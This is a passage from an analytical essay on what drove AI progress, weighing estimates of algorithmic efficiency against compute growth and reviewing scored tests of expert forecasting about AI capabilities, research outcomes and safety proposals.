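The numbers make more sense if the ingredients' effects multiply. A world with less of all three would then keep 40% × 50% × 50%, or 10%, of its progress and lose 90%. Respondents didn't necessarily have this model in mind, and each saw only some of the questions, so the medians don't have to be consistent with one another. No one can rerun the decade to check them, but researchers can estimate how much each ingredient improved.

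### Effective compute

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. Researchers use effective compute to put such savings and larger computers on the same scale:

effective compute = M × C.

C is the number of operations used in training, and M is how many times more operations an older reference method would need to get the same result. With Hernandez and Brown's figure of 44 for M, a 2019 training run that used ten times as much compute as AlexNet would have 440 times as much effective compute.

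For language models, hardly anyone retrains old designs at modern sizes, so Ho and colleagues estimated M statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 published models, 103 of them transformers, and recorded each one's size, training data, year and loss on standard texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods make every weight and every token count for more as the years pass. In simplified form, it is

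L = E + A/(N × eᵍᵗ)ᵃ + B/(D × eʰᵗ)ᵇ.

As before, L is the loss, E is the part of it that no model could avoid, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The new letters are t, the number of years since the start of the data, and g and h, the yearly rates of improvement. If a model from 2022 has a lower loss than one from 2017 with the same N and D, then g or h must be above zero. After t years, a developer can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of eᵍᵗ and D smaller by a factor of eʰᵗ. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of M = e⁽ᵍ⁺ʰ⁾ᵗ.

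Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, and by a factor of roughly 22,000 over the decade to 2023. Physical compute grew by a factor of about ten million over the same period. The two factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Ten million is 7 powers of ten and 22,000 is 4.3, so compute supplied 62% of the combined 11.3 and better algorithms supplied 38%.

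By this measure, the survey respondents gave far too much weight to the price of hardware. Compute grew by 7 powers of ten, and a twentyfold fall in price accounts for only 1.3 of them. Most of the rest came from companies spending more. If nothing else had changed, making hardware four times as expensive would have reduced the growth in effective compute by 0.6 of its 11.3 powers of ten, or 5%. Halving algorithmic progress would have reduced it by 19%, compared with the survey's 50%. The respondents could argue that companies would have spent less if chips had been worse value, or that usefulness does not rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Both are plausible, but the effects would have to be very large to turn 5% into the survey's 60%.

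M is estimated as a residual, so it includes anything that lets a newer model do better with the same number of weights and tokens. Cleaner text is one example, so "algorithmic progress" in this sense is partly progress in data. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and size. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. Algorithms would still account for 3.3 of 10.3 powers of ten, or 32%.

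### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the individual reductions came to a factor of 21.7 relative to an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer, but the full set of changes reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9, evidently because the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

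They found much of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two curves gave the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute budgets and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets.

A growing advantage of this kind appears whenever one scaling law is steeper than another. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.06 for an old method and C^−0.08 for a new one, and that they perform equally well at some small budget, which we can call 1. To match the old method at budget C, the new one needs only C^0.75:

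- At C = 10,000 it needs 1,000, a tenfold saving.
- At C = 100 million it needs 1 million, a hundredfold saving.

The changes to transformers since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by about the same factor at every size. The other gain that grew with scale came from Chinchilla's better division of compute between weights and text, which gave a gain of about 3.7 times at 2023 compute budgets. The researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and the two changes whose gains grew with scale made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

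For a developer with only 10¹⁶ operations of compute, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over the same period. A small test could also have made the transformer look like another modest improvement, much as Banko and Brill's tests on a million words favoured a method that did worst on a billion.

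The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero.

The evidence for 352 times is fairly weak, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and small errors in the exponents become large errors after such a long extrapolation. Kaplan's team had misjudged the best model size by extrapolating from small models. LSTMs might also scale better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with a factor of only about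 7, or 20% of the logarithmic gain from algorithms, compared with 72% here. Ho and colleagues noted that their figure could be too low if the transformer's main benefit was to make additional compute more productive.

Neither estimate isolates the effect of data very well. Patel and Han (2026) tested that effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model-building recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Because the training texts differed, Patel and Han could not compare losses, so they compared scores on ten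 fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have gotten one without the other. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction.

This is a good reason not to equate "algorithms" with "clever architectures". But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work went into making large training runs possible, by keeping the numbers inside the network stable and fitting the calculation into memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure this benefit, because these problems don't arise at that size. Small models also have little room for useless text, so filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones.

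### Recent estimates and Anthropic's figures

All the loss-based estimates stop before reasoning models or leave out the training that makes them reason. Ho and other colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by skills instead. The difficulty is that benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. The team's solution resembles chess ratings, which can compare players who never met. It gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d, and assumes that the model's score is

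1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))),

where s sets how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Since each benchmark shares some models with others, the fit can place all of them on one scale. The team then compared capability with training compute. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain account of the work, developers needed about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

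Other estimates range widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three that agree on a halving time of six to eight months, including Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a much higher rate. It looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

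| Estimate | What it measures | Reduction in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large budgets | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Amodei, 2025 | A guess | about 4 times |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores of leading models | about 6 times |
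| MIRI | Benchmark scores of the cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The higher estimates cover more recent years and count reasoning and other training after pre-training. MIRI's estimate also measures how efficiently a developer can catch up to an existing level of capability, which is easier than reaching that level first. For example, a small model can learn from text that a larger one wrote, and its training budget does not include the resources used to train the larger one. So the table does not show that progress sped up thirtyfold, though it may well have sped up.

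In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His main evidence was that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about five times GPT-4's training compute. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year for the four years after GPT-4's training, it rose about 1,300-fold in total while compute rose fivefold. Algorithms would then account for roughly 82% of the gain in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, about twice their share in the decade before.

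The company also published comparisons of pre-training loss with its own index of capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of its Sonnet model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses OpenAI's published losses to point out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pre-training despite being almost three years apart. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and reasoning, but mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

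Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did. The figures may also be less typical of other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The claim flatters Anthropic, but it led McCandlish to support a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

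### Dividing credit among ingredients that multiply

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his claim about algorithms, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments isn't counted in the total for any finished model. If a laboratory uses 10²⁷ operations to discover a method and 10²⁵ to train a model with it, the usual accounting shows a small training run and a large algorithmic gain.

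Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how much this can change the division of credit. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli uses a model in which

speed of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

up to a constant. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up 2.1 times. If the company also quadruples its compute, progress speeds up four times. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy more compute for them, and that AI's share falls below half once we count this. Someone could answer that the company bought the compute because of AI, so AI should get the credit for that too. The two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about the share.

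The same thing happens with effective compute. Suppose physical compute and efficiency each rise tenfold, so that effective compute goes from 1 to 100. Either change alone would have added 9. The remaining 81 comes from the two changes together, and arithmetic gives no way to divide it between them. Using logarithms credits each ingredient with half of the growth, but only by convention.

That convention stops working when the gain from an algorithm depends on scale. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 10 in small runs and by 100 in runs 10,000 times larger. Moving from a small run with the old method to a large run with the new one gives a million-fold increase, or six powers of ten. If the developer enlarges the run first, compute accounts for four of the six and the method for two. If the developer switches methods first, the method accounts for one and compute for five.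 Compute's share of the same improvement is therefore 67% or 83%, depending on the order.

Measuring more often reduces the problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI companies probably compare their newest method with one from a few months earlier, at about the size they currently train. The scale changes little between such comparisons, so much less of the credit is in dispute. But most published estimates compare methods many years apart, and the companies keep their own comparisons private.

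These results support one version of the case for scale but weaken another. Sutton claimed that methods able to use more computation eventually beat the rest, and the growing gap between transformers and LSTMs is what he would expect. The small savings from later changes to the transformer also support Amodei's view that most clever techniques matter little. But the view that developers could simply keep enlarging the GPT-3 or GPT-4 recipe is harder to defend, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models improved so much on GPT-4 with so little additional compute. Amodei's broader list of ingredients is consistent with this improvement, but its breadth makes his hypothesis much less a claim about scale.

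The evidence therefore gives some support to the 83% of language researchers who doubted in 2022 that existing techniques would be enough, though nobody tested their view directly because developers kept changing the techniques. It gives much less support to the half of the field that expected linguistic structure to be the missing ingredient, since better-filtered text and rewards for correct answers produced a good part of the improvement.

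## Scored tests of expert foresight

Most survey statements about ingredients have no deadline, so nobody can score them yet, but several groups have collected forecasts that can be checked. Some asked what AI systems would be able to do by a given date and what it would cost to train them. Others asked researchers to pick the better of two ideas before seeing any results.

### The 2022 tournament

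The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually good at predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants argued in teams, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's mind much.

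By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
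| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The first three results could have taken many values, so each figure is best read as the chance of a score at least that high. A well-calibrated forecaster will give the actual result less than 10% about one time in ten, so a low figure is not necessarily a mistake. But the superforecasters were surprised in the same direction all four times. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get four figures as low as theirs (20.1% or less) about once in 600 tries, and four as low as the experts' (43.5% or less) about once in 28. The questions are not independent, because better language models raised all four results, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

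The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. One reason is that experts also expected more from climate technology, and expected too much. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress, which happened to be right for AI.

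Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend formula. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

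The experts were an unusual sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he has, and close to zero otherwise.

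### Forecasts of hardware, spending and efficiency

Three of the tournament's questions were about inputs to AI progress: the price of computing hardware, the cost of the largest training run, and how much less compute a network would need to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Hadshar compared participants' forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI's researchers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (2023).

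| Input | Superforecasters | Estimate from data |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar of hardware | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ by the end of 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $43–50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 6–11%, from 2024 to 2050 | about 210%, from 2009 to 2022 |
| Yearly reduction in compute needed for image recognition | 1.2 to 1.6 times, from 2024 to 2030 | about 2.5 times, up to 2022 |

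On these estimates, OpenAI had already spent more on GPT-4 than superforecasters expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024. The forecasters could not have known this, because OpenAI had not yet announced the model. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, soon exceeded the experts' median of $60 million as well. Stanford University's AI Index put the cost of its compute at about $191 million.

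The long-run forecast looks worse. Superforecasters' median answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million to only about $300 million by 2050. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets, and that the existing trend could not last much longer. Another argument was that language models would run short of data, so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. Developers did train smaller models on more text after Chinchilla, but they also bought far more compute.

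*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives the hardware estimate, which is six times the superforecasters' figure for a year later. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because the question asked for retail prices, and large buyers reportedly pay a third to a half as much. Some participants also relied on outdated price data, so they predicted prices higher than the current ones.

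The efficiency forecast is hard to score because researchers had moved on to other goals, and few were still trying to do the measured task with less compute. OpenAI had set up a public list for new results, but one team noticed that nobody had submitted any. For language models, published estimates of efficiency gains since 2012 start at about 1.9 times a year, which is above the whole range that superforecasters gave for images.

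Each of these questions had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts. Only five to seven of the experts specialised in AI, so the "expert" figures show little about what AI researchers believed.

Modest disagreements about inputs can greatly change the results of a model that compounds them for decades. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had built a model of when enough compute would be available to train AI that transforms the economy. Her median date was 2050 when she published it in 2020, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Hadshar ran the model with the superforecasters' inputs and got a median of about 2090. Cotra had forecast a billion-dollar training run by 2025, so if she erred on spending, it was in the opposite direction.

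Participants' answers about the distant future also failed a consistency test, which can be applied before the outcomes are known. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. Any such year before 2070 would also fall before 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. During the tournament, the experts who completed this survey had given 16.9% for 2100.

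### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts for a single year have mostly been more accurate. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The 421 respondents came mainly from the site's newsletter and its followers on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

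| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering, where 1 is an expert's baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
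| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and excludes some of the strongest models. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it put the result at 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

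Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Respondents also overestimated public concern, forecasting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

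People who expected human-level machines before 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A good one-year record therefore helps little in deciding whose long-range timeline to believe. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

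### Why one year was easier than three

The revenue forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the starting figure that respondents saw, but revenue actually grew about 4.8 times from the correct starting figure. That difference alone makes a one-year forecast too low by a factor of 1.4. Because errors in a growth rate compound, the forecast would be too low by a factor of almost three if the same error continued for three years. The rest of the forecast's error came from the starting figure, which was several months out of date.

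A longer forecast period also gives developers more time to introduce a new method. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and nearly two years before OpenAI previewed o1. A participant could have extended every trend correctly and still have missed the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics. By the time AI Digest ran its survey, reasoning models existed, and OpenAI had announced that o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents therefore didn't have to predict the biggest surprise, although some answered before the organisers updated the reference scores.

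The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time horizon, because the forecasters were different people. AI Digest's readers were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost any other group, which makes forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. Scoring benchmarks as percentages also limits the error, since a forecast can be only a few points too low when the score is already close to 100%. Revenue has no ceiling, and the one-year forecast for it was too low by almost half.

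The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the following year. It counts 33 of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions don't include probabilities, so the 48% success rate could reflect either poor judgment or bold predictions.

The tournament and the AI Digest survey both covered periods of rapid AI progress, so neither can show which forecasters would notice a slowdown first.

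### Guessing which idea will work

Forecasting next year's benchmark scores requires no opinion about which method will produce them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested that more specific skill by asking researchers to compare two methods before seeing the results. As Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) describe in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the test worked like this:

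1. A language model went through conference papers and extracted pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks.
2. It wrote a description of each method without mentioning the results. Students checked the pairs used for testing against the original papers.
3. The forecaster read both descriptions and the list of benchmarks, and picked the method that would win on more of them.

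The human forecasters were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, including reasoning and AI agents. Most had published on their assigned topic. They judged 45 pairs in total and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues also calculated a "ceiling" by counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, which raised the score to 60%. But they chose those researchers using the same 45 pairs, so luck inflates the figure. If five people each guess nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them will get 69% right on average. The 60% therefore isn't evidence that some of the researchers had real skill.

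The experts did not agree with one another much either. An individual's answer matched the majority answer among the five 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people answering by coin toss would match their majority 69% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the results rule out a strong ability to pick winners from a description, but not a modest one. A majority vote that picked the winner 60% of the time in the long run would still get 22 or fewer of the 45 right about one time in twelve. The pairs may also have been unusually hard, since Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset.

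The researchers then trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The full test provides much stronger evidence, because the system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs. Each of those pairs included at least one method published after the model's training data ended. The outcomes were therefore partly predictable, and the experts either did not know the relevant patterns or could not apply them in nine minutes.

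Models without this training scored around 50%. Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh, because independent coin tosses would score only 25%. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to pick the right method both times for its answer to count as correct, while the human experts had to be right only once.

The trained system may have learned superficial cues. It slightly favored longer and more complicated ideas, but adding a famous laboratory's name to the description of the losing method did not make it choose that method, and it was about as accurate whether the newer or the older method won. Wen and colleagues also tried it on 33 comparisons from unpublished research, in which each idea had taken over 100 hours on average to carry out. It predicted 21 correctly, which is encouraging, but guessing would do at least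 as well about 8% of the time.

A deeper limit of the experiment is that its "right" answers come from papers whose authors usually favoured one of the methods they compared. Narang's team at Google found that most published improvements to the transformer made no meaningful difference when they tested them in the same code. A forecaster who correctly doubted such an improvement would lose points in this experiment, because the original paper reported a win. The system may therefore have learned partly which methods researchers report as better. A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), used results from public leaderboards, which still depend on what researchers report, and also found that small models trained for the task could match or beat leading general ones.

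Most of these comparisons are also between narrow techniques, such as two ways of making a model harder to manipulate. Someone who cannot predict which of those will work better may still be right that better data matters more than a new architecture.

### Judging safety proposals

Safety research often has no benchmark for telling which idea was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals based on real ones, and ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

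Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same problem matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell to 49%. Agreement rose to 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence afterwards, but these cases were less than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and allowed comparisons between proposals for different problems. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

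That figure comes from pairs chosen because the answer seemed clear, so it greatly overstates how often safety researchers agree. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements arose because people expected different things to happen, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% arose because people weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 17% because one person misread the proposal. Only the first kind is a disagreement about a forecast, which an experiment could sometimes settle.

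Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the others were close to chance. The models had difficulty partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. With the prompt removed, they did 17 percentage points better on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Longer reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its low-effort setting.

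Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the test measures agreement with ten people, who could all be wrong. A low score does not necessarily mean bad judgment. If a similar test had been built in 2007 from the preferences of leading deep learning researchers, a model would have scored well by recommending layer-by-layer pre-training. The 77% is therefore not comparable with the 48.9% in Wen's experiment, where experts predicted an actual result.

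### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers can run a small experiment and use the result to decide what to try next, so they seldom have to predict which idea will work best from a description alone. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains that skill at this matters because someone who picks more informative experiments learns more from the same compute. If one researcher needs ten training runs to find a good method and another needs five, the second has in effect doubled the laboratory's compute.

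A bad first guess uses up only one small experiment, and the result helps in choosing what to try next. A researcher or model can make good progress this way without being very good at predicting which idea will work best.

It is less clear how far this skill extends to the largest training runs, where a laboratory can afford only one or two attempts. Developers have to choose the method for such a run based on much smaller experiments, but the ranking of methods can change with size, as it did for Tay's ten architectures. Someone who chooses small experiments perfectly could therefore still recommend the wrong method for a large run. To test this, researchers would have to record which method each expert or model recommends after the small experiments, then train all the candidates with perhaps a thousand times as much compute. That would be expensive, but AI companies already do part of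 it whenever they scale up a new design, and they could record their staff's predictions beforehand.

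## How far the record justifies discounting expert forecasts

Someone who is bad at picking the better of two methods could still be good at forecasting what AI will be able to do. The argument for doubting those forecasts too has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts have often been wrong about which ingredients matter.
2. The causes of those errors persist.
3. Forecasts of capabilities depend on judgments about ingredients.
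4. Such forecasts therefore deserve less weight than the experts' standing suggests.

Discounting a forecast means staying closer to what one would have believed without it, not believing the opposite. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some capability requires a new ingredient, and an expert says that it does. If experts say this four times as often when it is true as when it is false, the reader should move to 80%. If they say it 1.5 times as often, the reader should move to 60%. Going below 50% would make sense only if experts said it more often when it was false than when it was true.

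### How often experts have been wrong

One objection to the first premise is that the record consists largely of memorable failures. Larger collections of forecasts that were not selected for failure are better evidence.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. If experts had known something useful about the date, they should have agreed with one another more than non-experts did, though a similar spread does not prove similar accuracy.

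The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test in politics and economics, with about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts clearly beat a group of undergraduates, as Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment*, so the common claim that the study proved experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts goes too far. Collins adds that expertise raised confidence more than accuracy.

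Tetlock also kept some forecasting questions from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. This is weak evidence, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, but it suggests checking whether experts on a topic can beat outsiders at one-year forecasts before trusting their twenty-year forecasts.

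The first premise therefore holds in a moderate form. Experts' long-range forecasts have often been little better than simple rules, but how much better depends on the topic. The Dartmouth proposal, Moravec's date of 1986 and Lenat's plans for Cyc were far too optimistic, while Wilks and Marcus were too pessimistic about what learning from text could achieve. Errors in both directions are a good reason to widen the range of dates for future capabilities, but a weaker reason to make every date earlier.

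### When ten failures are really three

Failed forecasts are weaker evidence against experts if they share a cause. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance, that experts are unreliable about what AI cannot do. This person then learns of ten failed forecasts, each twice as likely if the experts are unreliable as if they are reliable. If the failures are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of unreliability rises to 99%. If they reflect only three separate mistakes, they multiply the odds by 2³, or 8, and the chance rises to 47%.

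Much of the record looks like the second case. Wilks doubted that statistics could produce summaries, Bender and Koller doubted that a text-only model could add three and five, and LeCun doubted that such a model could learn what happens to an object on a moving table. Several of Marcus's ten limits also fit this case. All of these people underestimated how much a network could learn from predicting enough text, and someone who avoided that single mistake would have got nearly all of these forecasts right.

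Correlation among experts' views weakens the evidence from their agreement, just as it weakens the evidence from their failures. About 360 respondents to the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. They had read many of the same papers and seen the same models fail, so their answers amount to far fewer than 360 separate pieces of evidence.

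### Experts who were right early

Some experts were right when most of their colleagues were wrong. LeCun returned to neural networks when other researchers mocked them, and Amodei wrote his memo on compute before GPT-2 existed. Such successes may not be enough reason to seek out these experts and trust their next predictions.

A good record can be luck, because researchers held many different positions and one of them had to turn out right. If 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all six right. Suppose instead that 5% of forecasters have real skill and answer each question correctly 80% of the time, while the rest guess. A skilled forecaster gets all six right with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%, and a guesser with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Someone with a perfect record then has a 47% chance of being skilled, which is much higher than 5% but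 still less than even. This calculation assumes that we know everything the person predicted. If admirers remember six successes and forget six failures, the record is almost no evidence of skill.

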